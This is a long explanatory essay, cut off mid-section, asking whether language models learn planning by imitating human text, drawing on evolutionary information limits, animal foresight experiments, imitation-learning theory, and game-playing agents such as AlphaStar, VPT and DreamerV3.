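# Does imitating human text let AI models skip the evolutionary difficulty of planning?

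## Planning, evolution and the argument from copying

Planning means choosing actions by first considering what they would lead to. People plan, and some other animals may too. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out a plan when asked, but it is less clear whether anything like planning happens inside the network. These models learn mostly by predicting text written by people, who can plan. Some writers conclude that a model picks up planning from its human authors and so skips the slow process by which evolution produced it. Others suspect that models learn something simpler that gives similar results most of the time.

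A drive to work can show the difference between habit and planning. A woman who takes the same bridge every morning turns left at the lights out of habit, without thinking, and may do the same on a Saturday when she meant to go to the shops. One morning the radio reports that the bridge is shut. She imagines taking the ring road, remembers that it jams before nine, imagines the longer route through the next village, and takes that. This is planning, because she imagined two possible futures and chose what to do by comparing them.

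Mugan and MacIver (2020) distinguish habit from planning in the same way in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*. An animal acting from habit chooses based on past experience, without considering outcomes. When it plans, it works forward from possible actions to their results, which takes more computation but lets it cope with circumstances it has never met. Habits and inborn reflexes are both heuristics, meaning rules that map features of the present situation to an action without considering possible futures.

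### Selection by outcomes

Natural selection works without planning. Mutation and recombination produce variants, and the genomes of those that leave more offspring become more common. This is outcome selection, which keeps or strengthens whatever led to success. It does not separately reward good decisions. An antelope that chooses a clever escape route but dies of a parasite a few days later leaves no more descendants than a dull one that dies the same week.

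Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he first derived in 1995 on how fast selection can add information to a species' observable traits. If each pair of parents has b offspring on average, the limit is about log₂(b/2) bits per generation. A bit is one binary choice, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained one bit. With eight offspring per pair, the limit is two bits per generation for all traits combined, including eyes, immune system, limbs and brain. Worden puts the brain's share below one bit per generation.

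The physicist David MacKay had reached a far larger number in 1999, using a model in which fitness is the sum of many good and bad bits in the genome. With sexual recombination, his population could gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Worden calculates that for humans this is up to 10,000 bits per generation. He replies that fitness is nothing like a sum. He compares the brain to a chain of enzymes that an organism needs, in which the failure of one makes the rest useless.

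A later proof supports neither side fully. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, showed that a population can gain at most k × N × C bits of information per generation. Here N is the population size, k is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring (one without sex, two if selection acts on both parents), and C measures how much fitness varies. C cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the best genotype's fitness relative to the average. So if the fittest animals leave four times the average number of offspring, each parent contributes at most two bits. A large population can therefore gain much more than Worden allowed, although the gain per individual is still only a few bits. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter limits to models that left out chance. They also found that, under strong selection, most of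 the permitted information is about how the population changes along the way, and comparatively little is about where it ends up.

Worden concludes from his limit that the human brain has gained very little design information in two million years, compared with what the mammalian brain already held. This conclusion does not follow from the looser bound. But both sides agree that evolution's signal consists of births and deaths, which do not show which thought or move was good.

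### Which animals plan

Selection can favour planning only if it helps an animal survive or reproduce. Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator chased it. One version of the prey made a new plan before each move by exploring up to 5,000 imagined states, covering its own moves and the predator's. The other version acted from habit, replaying whole paths that had succeeded before and favouring the more rewarding ones. In open surroundings, which stood for open water, habit did about as well as planning because the successful paths were all much alike. Habit also did about as well on very cluttered ground. Between these extremes, where open patches alternate with cover as on a savanna, the right path depended on what the predator did, and habit did much worse than planning. Vertebrates that moved onto land some 380 million years ago could see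 about a hundred times further than in water, so Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move may have made planning advantageous.

The simulated prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator from the start. The result therefore bears on what planning is worth to an animal that already has the parts for it, and leaves open how hard those parts are to evolve. The habits, moreover, came from the planner: Mugan and MacIver stocked the habit system with successful paths that the planning system had generated. A store of a planner's finished paths was enough to match the planner where situations repeat and too little where they vary. (The habit system replayed each path blind, whatever the predator did, so a copyist that adjusted to circumstances should have done better.)

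Evidence from real animals is patchier. In an experiment by Raby and colleagues, eight scrub-jays learned that one of two rooms offered breakfast and the other did not. They had only powdered food, which they could not store, until one evening they unexpectedly got food they could hide. They put an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. Canada jays failed a similar test. A second review, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, adds that critics dispute whether such results show foresight, and that some have not replicated.

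Much of the dispute concerns the "spoon test", in which an animal sees a problem, later chooses a tool somewhere else, and later still gets to use it. Apes and crows have passed. The objection is that they may choose the tool because they like it, having got food with it before, and not because they are thinking of the future. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a version to address this. Their crows first learned to use three tools on three devices. In the test, a crow saw one baited device, chose among five objects five minutes later, and reached the device ten minutes after that. The right tool changed from trial to trial, so a crow could not succeed by always picking a favourite. Of the four crows that completed training, three chose correctly in nine, seven and seven trials out of ten, and the fourth in three,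 where chance would give two. Boeckle and colleagues take this as planning but do not completely rule out associative learning. The birds had already learned which tool went with which device, so remembering the device might have brought its tool to mind directly.

Elephants did worse on a different test. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, dropped food into a tube that forks into two exits. Four-year-old children cover both exits at once, while great apes and two-year-olds in the original study covered only one. Only one of the twelve elephants came to cover both with any regularity, and she first did so after 205 trials, which looks more like trial and error than foresight. This is weak evidence that elephants can't plan for both outcomes, though, because bending a trunk under two openings is awkward, and she often missed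 the food even when she covered both. Hope and colleagues also cite unpublished work in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both exits on the first trial.

### How hard was it to evolve?

The dispute over whether crows plan bears on how difficult planning was to evolve. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived over 300 million years ago. If crows plan and that ancestor did not, planning evolved at least twice and probably did not require extraordinary luck. If crows only learn associations, human planning may be nearly the only case, and we can infer very little about difficulty from a single success.

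The reason is a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe for intelligence in general. They compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation that looks back at its own history finds that evolution produced intelligence, so we can't tell from human existence alone which possibility is true.

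Biologists and astronomers discuss the unlucky possibility in terms of hard steps, an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard step as a change that is essential to the outcome and whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time available. Carter proposed one or two of them, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps five and a half billion. If intelligence usually arose quickly, humans should have found themselves on a younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched how long the planet stays habitable. Carter concluded that the typical time is far longer than any planet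 allows, and that Earth was lucky.

The fossil record does not show which evolutionary steps were hard. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates this with people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when we hear only from those who succeed. Three of the locks would take one, ten and a hundred hours on average. In his example of a successful attempt, each of the three took between 0.25 and 0.32 hours, so nobody could tell from the times which was hardest.

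Some evidence avoids the selection effect. An observer's own ancestors must have passed every necessary step, but clever animals need not have evolved on other branches of the tree. Octopuses use tools and remember, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolving from primitive nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants was probably not very hard. They add that nervous systems evolved only once, and that a crow's brain may work on principles that do not scale up to a human one. The timing model also allows at most one hard step in the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzees, which leaves room for the one Carter had in mind.

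Part of the disagreement is philosophical. The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses with more observers, implies that intelligence is almost certainly easy to evolve. Without that rule, Shulman and Bostrom find the evidence mixed. Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. In their account, intelligence evolved late because the Earth's surface had to become habitable in stages, which included gaining oxygen. They add that a trait may look unique because its first owners kept rivals out, as humans may have done to other hominins, or because other lineages that had it died out. They present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's, not a refutation. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps still fits most of the facts.

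These estimates concern human-level intelligence as a whole, and none isolates planning, so the difficulty of evolving planners is uncertain, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. In the argument from copying, that difficulty determines how much a model gains by imitating human text. Even if planning was easy to evolve, the model avoids a long wait, and if it was hard, the model also avoids needing the luck that evolution needed to produce it.

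### The shortcut

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The usual way to set them is gradient descent, which runs the network on an example, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the examples come from existing text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it.

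Pretraining on human text is largely imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce a demonstrator's actions or words without scoring their results. If a traveller's diary describes a route that left its author stranded, the model still scores well for predicting that route. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so it is a kind of outcome selection, like evolution.

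The pseudonymous blogger tailcalled gave the clearest early statement of the shortcut in a late 2022 post, *Where do you get your capabilities from?* Tailcalled argues that any useful ability must have a source, and describes three. First, programmers can write code for common tasks, but there are far too many tasks to cover this way. Second, a search can select whatever has good consequences, which tailcalled calls consequentialism. This category includes reinforcement learning, gradient descent, much of human thought and, as a very inefficient case, evolution. Third, because capable agents already exist, "an AI can just mimic the things humans do".

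The post distinguishes borrowing human abilities through imitation from two related kinds of training. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they mostly reason about whether the advice would do harm rather than trying it out, so the chatbot gains from their judgement and hardly at all from real consequences. A system that learns to predict raw recordings of the world mostly has no capable agent to imitate, so what it gains is closer to a map of the world. Tailcalled expects that imitation can reach human level and a little beyond, because one model can learn from the best people in every field, but that it cannot produce abilities far above the human range. On this view, all ability ultimately comes from consequentialism, and an imitator acquires it indirectly by copying.

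That broad use of "consequentialism" obscures a distinction that the question of planning depends on. Evolution selects on consequences that have already happened, while a planner selects on consequences it represents beforehand. One commenter under the post argued that an agent that changes course when in pain and keeps going when it feels pleasure would count as consequentialist, even if everything it does is reflex. The post's examples of what the model GPT-3 learned from text are the capital of Germany and the answer to 2+2. A model can learn a fact or a bit of arithmetic from text regardless of how the writer arrived at it, but it is not obvious that it can learn planning in the same way.

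People also disagree about how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. The post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* attributes most of it to imitation rather than reinforcement learning (RL). A commenter objected that companies would presumably shift computing power towards whichever method produced larger gains, until additional computing power produced about the same gain with either.

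Applied to planning, the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution produced planning by selecting on outcomes, which was slow and may have needed luck.
2. Humans came out of that process, and they plan.
3. Human text records the products of their planning, such as recipes, itineraries, proofs and computer programs.
4. Pretraining adjusts a network until it predicts such text well, and so can reproduce text like it.
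5. So the network acquires planning without repeating the search in premise 1.

The first premise is sound apart from its claim about luck, and few people would dispute the second. The third is true of the products of planning, though a finished itinerary may not show the routes its author considered and dropped. The fourth describes how the training works. The problem is the last step, because a network can learn to reproduce the products of planning in more than one way.

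The model might run an internal search, in which the network represents possible future steps, compares their results and uses the comparison to choose its output. The driver picturing the ring road and the village is doing this. The model might instead be an amortised policy, a network that has learned from the results of many past searches to output directly what a search would have chosen. A taxi driver who has dealt with every closure in town for twenty years may simply know the turning. Or the model might hold a collection of heuristics, like a visitor who usually arrives by following the car in front.

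On an ordinary morning all three drivers take the same road, so a passenger could not tell them apart. They differ when two bridges close at once and nobody has driven the detour before. The first can still work out a route. The second may find one if the detour resembles earlier ones, and the third will find one only if the car in front is going the right way.

The answer also matters for AI safety, where researchers call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Humans are the usual biological parallel, and some infer from them that gradient descent could produce such models too, much as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining with evolution. If copying human text teaches a model to search internally, imitation could produce mesa-optimizers even though nobody scored the model on whether its plans worked. But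 the model might instead learn an amortised policy or heuristics, which could let it write excellent plans without searching internally.

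## Why copying a planner is cheaper than learning from outcomes

The argument from copying depends on imitation being much easier than trial and error. A combination lock shows how much easier it can be. Suppose the lock opens only after 20 correct moves in a row, with 10 choices for each move and no sign of progress until the end. Only one of the 10²⁰ possible sequences works, so a thief guessing at random a million times a second would need about three million years on average.

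The thief also learns almost nothing from each guess. A pass/fail result provides at most one bit, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. He already knows that he will almost certainly fail, and a failure rules out only one of 10²⁰ sequences. Averaged over both results, a guess provides about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits. Someone who watches the owner open the lock learns all 20 moves. Each move is one of ten options, so it provides log₂10, or about 3.3 bits. One demonstration provides about 66 bits, enough to specify the whole combination.

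Most of the difficulty comes from the lack of feedback along the way. If the lock clicked after every correct move, the thief would need at most ten tries per move, or 200 in total. Nobody knows how often evolution got similar feedback on the way to planning, from partial planners that already helped animals survive.

The watcher knows the owner's 20 moves but not how the owner found them, so a lock with a new combination leaves him with 10²⁰ possibilities to search. If he watches the owner open thousands of locks whose combinations follow from something visible, such as the serial number, he may work out the rule, or he may just memorise the most common combinations.

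### Do copying errors add up?

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that small errors in cloning can compound over a long task. For example, a network that learned to steer from recordings of a good driver will eventually drift onto the verge. The recordings don't show how to get back, because the good driver never drove there, so the network may keep making mistakes for the rest of the trip.

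Suppose the network errs in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and the task has T steps. The first error can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to errors at up to T steps, so the expected number of errors is at most T²ε. For a 20-step task and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 4 errors. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected total would be 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that no tighter bound holds in general, because errors do compound this badly in some tasks.

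In a remedy called DAgger, the network steers, the expert provides the action it would take in each situation the network reaches, and the network trains on those answers. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program, DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Pretraining has no equivalent, because the people who wrote the text are not there to explain how they would carry on from a model's half-finished mistake.

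The classical bound turned out to be too gloomy for the way language models learn. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the error measure in pretraining. If the network gave probability p to the action that the expert actually took, the loss is log(1/p), so confident mistakes are very expensive. Over a whole demonstration, the losses add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the entire sequence. Training therefore pushes the network to match whole sequences. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster, Block and Misra proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

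shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the copy collects on average than the expert. R is the most reward the whole task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the formula.

The proof depends on the first point where the copy and the expert disagree. Until then, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere on a trip is the same whether the expert or the copy is steering. Even if everything goes wrong afterwards, the copy loses at most R.

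Like the lock's 66 bits, the logarithm of |Π| measures how much information it takes to single out one policy among all the candidates. With 10²⁰ candidate sequences, the formula guarantees a 90% success rate, with 95% confidence, after about 4,000 demonstrations. That is far more than a lock requires, since one demonstration is enough, but it is still a tiny fraction of 10²⁰ guesses.

Human text only partly meets the conditions of this result. The network must share its weights across steps, which language models do. It must also be able to represent the expert, or the penalty for length can return. A network may fail this condition if it has too few serial steps to carry out the author's search. Human experts also vary, since the same person would word the same proof differently on another day. With a variable expert, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations,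 so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length if the task gives reward at every step, but not if it gives a single reward at the end, as for a proof that is either right or wrong.

Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy expert networks that controlled a simulated walking figure or played the Atari game BeamRider. The copies did not get noticeably worse on longer tasks. In a test closer to language, where the networks had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, the copies got worse as the strings grew, apparently because the expert had to be more complex to handle longer strings. These results suggest that the length of a plan affects an imitator less than the complexity of the system that produced it.

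### What the base model has to cover

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and good imitation makes that stage more efficient too. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes this gain in terms of coverage, the extent to which a base model (a language model straight after pretraining) already gives some probability to good answers. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, across all possible answers, of the probability that the best achievable model gives an answer divided by the probability that the base model gives it. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best model always gives one particular answer and the base model gives it once in a thousand tries, the coefficient is 1,000, which is roughly how many answers someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good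 one by chance.

They proved that an algorithm that can learn about the model only by sampling from it must draw at least about that many samples, up to a ceiling that depends on how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The only way around this is to get a reward for a large share of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text. Their proof uses a case with a single hidden good answer. The algorithm can either keep drawing answers until the good one appears or search blindly through settings of the model's adjustable values, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of values.

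With the lock, even a poor copy removes most of the search. Blind guessing needs 10²⁰ tries, but a network that gets each move right half the time opens the lock about once in a million tries, and one that is right 90% of the time opens it about once in eight. Foster and colleagues also found a counterpart to the clicking lock. Under a further assumption, an algorithm that explores one token at a time depends on how well the base model covers each next token rather than whole answers.

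With poor coverage, learning takes more computation, but it doesn't necessarily take many graded answers. If the reward depends linearly on features of the answer, an algorithm that explores deliberately can choose a small number of informative answers to grade. But *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any method may need exponentially many graded answers in the worst case to improve much on the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in experiments, where models that gave a target text almost no probability never learned to produce it from pass/fail rewards.

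A model can cover plans well without covering the thinking behind them well. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which studies how next-token prediction leads to coverage, distinguishes covering a whole response from covering only its final answer. When only the answer counts, covering the answer is enough for someone who draws many responses and keeps the best. A base model could therefore be an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning on planning tasks even if it doesn't reproduce how the people who wrote its training text planned.

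### StarCraft and Minecraft

Games gave clear early evidence of how much training imitation saves, because researchers could run the same training with and without human play. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army over thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning in a league of almost 900 versions of itself and its rivals then took it above 99.8%.

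To find out how much the human games mattered, they trained several versions in a simplified setting, with one map and a limited number of steps. They rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
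| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The version without human games was weaker than StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. To explain this, Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight on the ground. When it starts building aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more games, so reinforcement learning steers it away from aircraft before it has learned what they are good for. Human games contain many examples of players using aircraft well, and the penalty for departing from human play keeps the agent using them while it practises. The simplified runs were short, so they do not show that an agent without human games would still fail with more training.

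AlphaStar had no built-in search. The network chose each action directly, yet it followed strategies that take thousands of actions to work. We can't determine from its ratings whether it was an amortised policy that had learned the results of human planning and its own practice, or whether it had learned some internal search.

Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft tools from them, closely resembles the lock. The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) plays with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions a second. To get one wooden log, a player already facing a tree has to attack it for 60 actions in a row. Baker and colleagues estimate that an agent acting at random manages this with probability 1/2⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Getting a log is only the start of making a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than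 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from the frames before and after them. It inferred keypresses correctly about 91% of the time. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to predict the labelled actions. The agent could chop trees and craft, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

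Baker and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding each new item on the way to the diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random weights got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. With the same rewards, the agent that had first learned from the videos mastered everything up to making a furnace, but failed to smelt iron in it. Baker and colleagues attribute this failure to the imitator's very low chance of smelting iron by itself, which is an example of poor coverage. With extra imitation training on videos of the early game, the agent learned to smelt iron. It made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

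As in StarCraft, keeping the agent's behavior close to the imitator's helped. When Baker and colleagues removed this constraint, progress stalled, probably because the agent forgot skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

### Systems that learned without demonstrations

Other systems did well without anyone to copy. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started by imitating human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself and became stronger. This worked partly because a self-taught player gets much better feedback from Go than from the lock. When two equal players meet, each wins about half the time, so each result provides close to one bit of information. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the player, so the games never become hopeless or trivial.

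AlphaGo Zero also had a planner from the start, a search program that its programmers had written. They gave it the rules of Go, so it could work out exactly what any move would lead to. Before each move, the search used the network's guidance to explore possible continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to predict the move the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero therefore did learn by copying a planner, its own search program.

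Minecraft has no simple set of rules to search with, so DreamerV3, a system described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), had to learn its own model of the game. One network predicts what actions would lead to, another estimates how good the results are, and a third chooses actions. The third network learns mostly from play that the first network simulates up to 16 steps ahead. All the DreamerV3 agents trained on Minecraft in the paper found diamonds within 100 million steps without any human data, using one graphics processor for nine days. The imitation stage of VPT also took about nine days, but used 720 graphics processors.

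The comparison favors DreamerV3 because its version of the task was easier. Hafner and colleagues used the simpler controls of a Minecraft competition instead of a raw mouse and keyboard. They also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long. This removed the obstacle that reduced the chance of success for VPT's random agent to one in 2⁶⁰. DreamerV3 then received rewards for 12 items on the way to the diamond, which gave it feedback on partial progress.

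DreamerV3 also got most of its information from predicting observations rather than from reward. Its performance fell far more when Hafner and colleagues stopped observation prediction from shaping what the model learned than when they did the same with reward prediction. A game frame contains much more information than a reward signal, so a system that learns to predict frames learns something from every step, including those without a reward. Even so, Hafner says in a news article republished by Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes.

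AlphaGo Zero's designers wrote its search, and DreamerV3's designers built in the practice of trying out actions in a learned model, so neither system is a good example of planning emerging from outcome selection alone. DreamerV3 also doesn't look ahead while it plays. It takes actions directly from a network trained in that model, which makes it an amortised policy. Evolution had no designer to supply either part, so these successes provide little evidence about how hard planning is to discover from scratch.

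*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a later agent, Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recorded human play and then practised inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it clearly outperformed VPT's imitation-only agent using a hundredth of the data. Once a system has learned from recordings how a world works, it can use its model to try actions that the people in the recordings never took.

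### From reading a word to writing it

VPT needed an extra network to infer keypresses from what people did on screen. Training on text needs no such step, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers this one of the strangest features of language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he notes that when the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

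Animals can't turn predictions directly into actions. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict what a skateboarder will look and sound like, but to skate, they have to send commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple way to translate the predictions into those commands. People do imitate each other, but in Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from rewards in the brain. They are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. A base model has no such motives and copies both people equally well.

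Byrnes concludes that language models get most of their abilities from imitation, and illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof. His figures for the example are guesses, which he calls "somewhat-made-up". Each stage supplies a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raises the chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
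|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and all the reinforcement learning about 8. Pretraining's share is about 95%, slightly less than the 99% Byrnes gives it in the same passage. The starting figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ is probably too high, because a network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens would write any particular 100-token proof with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. A lower starting figure would add to pretraining's total and leave the 8 bits unchanged. Byrnes accepts that the balance could shift if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough.

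The calculation is weak because it treats all bits as equal. An untrained network cannot spell, so much of what pretraining adds is knowledge of words, grammar and mathematical notation. A model that wrote fluent nonsense in the style of a proof would already have gained a large part of the 156 bits without any planning. The last 8 bits raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to three in ten. If planning is what separates a correct proof from a fluent wrong one, counting bits does not show which stage of training produced the planning ability.

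## What written text records of planning and what it leaves out

What a language model can learn about planning from text depends on how much of their planning people write down. Mostly they write down the result. The number game Countdown gives a small example. Players combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, the target is 18, and each number has to appear once. A player hands in three lines:

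- 74 + 24 = 98
- 36 + 44 = 80
- 98 − 80 = 18

This is a finished plan and a short proof that the puzzle has a solution. Anyone can check it, but it doesn't show whether the player saw the answer at once or tried fifty other combinations first. There are up to 1,152 possible sequences, because each of the 24 first steps (six pairs of numbers and four operations) can be followed by 12 second steps and then 4 third steps.

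If asked how she solved the puzzle, the player might explain that the target is small and the numbers are large, so it made sense to form two similar sums and subtract one from the other. This justification, written afterwards, could help someone with the next puzzle, but it omits the combinations that failed, and she may have noticed the reason only after stumbling on the answer.

A search trace includes the failed attempts and backtracking that the three-line solution leaves out. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) print a trace that a simple search program wrote for the same puzzle. The program starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and lists several other first steps. It then goes back to the 30 and tries 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12, one subtraction away from 18. Because the program goes through all the options at one depth before going deeper, it moves on to other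 branches before trying that subtraction.

### Texts that keep the process

*Process vs. Product*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that training on finished work limits language models. Their training data includes published stories and working code, but not the editing or debugging. Schoolchildren, by contrast, learn long multiplication by practising the procedure, not by inferring it from a list of correct answers. Later models can work through long problems in writing, partly because developers trained them further with reinforcement learning, but ordinary text still leaves out the editing and debugging.

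Some kinds of text record more of the planning process. In a debugging thread on a programmers' forum, one person posts an error, another suggests a fix, the first reports that it changed nothing, and a third suggests looking elsewhere. A chess commentator may explain that White didn't take the bishop because doing so would have lost the queen three moves later. Worked solutions in a maths textbook include intermediate results but rarely failed attempts. People seem to write down dead ends mainly when someone else needs to know about them, and a person planning alone has little reason to.

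Even a detailed record has gaps. The same post describes a Google tool that learned from the edits programmers made as they worked. Starting from a blank file, it wrote a program much as a developer would, building a bare working skeleton and then adding features one at a time. But the tool had no record of what a programmer thought about during a five-minute pause.

Text that records the planning process may matter more than its quantity suggests, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of backtracking that a base model shows only occasionally. When text omits the process, the model has to predict in moments what took people hours to write, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has stressed. Some tasks are practically impossible to learn without the intermediate steps.

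### The parity puzzle

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* with a puzzle about parity. The learner gets a string of d bits. Half of the positions count, but the learner isn't told which. It has to answer whether those positions contain an odd or an even number of 1s. If the string is 10110101 and positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 count, they hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is odd.

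Being nearly right doesn't help with this puzzle. A learner that picks positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 instead of 1, 4, 5 and 8 gives the wrong answer whenever bits 7 and 8 differ, which is half the time. That is no better than chance, so the learner can't tell from its score that it is close. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of 16 positions.

The training examples could also include the intermediate steps. For the string above, the bits at positions 1 and 4 have an even sum and the bits at positions 5 and 8 have an odd sum, so the total is odd. To learn the first step, the learner only has to find one pair of positions among the 496 pairs in 32 bits. Each later step combines two results already written out.

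Wies and colleagues proved that with this working, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can reach any desired accuracy after a number of training updates that grows polynomially with d (like d² or d³). They also proved that without the working, its error rate stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The second result assumes gradient descent on all the data at once. Training on a few examples at a time can learn parity if the network starts from specially designed weights. In an experiment, a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned the 32-bit puzzle easily with the working but had learned nothing without it after more than two million updates.

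The positive result extends to any calculation that a computer can do in polynomial time. Such a calculation breaks into simple logical operations, each of which uses only a few earlier results, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training text includes the result of every operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these calculations are impossible to learn efficiently from questions and answers alone.

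The theorem applies only when someone writes out every step, but published proofs skip most of them. The steps in the parity puzzle also contain no dead ends. They show the work of someone who already knows which positions count, and a network trained on them would need retraining if those positions changed. The theorem therefore explains why worked solutions help a learner so much, but the learner doesn't pick up whatever search produced them.

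### Training on search traces

A search is also a calculation, so a network might learn to search if its training text included every step. Two 2024 studies tested this with search traces generated by programs.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, used A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left. It explores the place with the lowest total, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The researchers logged these steps as text and trained some Transformers on the log followed by the route, and others on the route alone.

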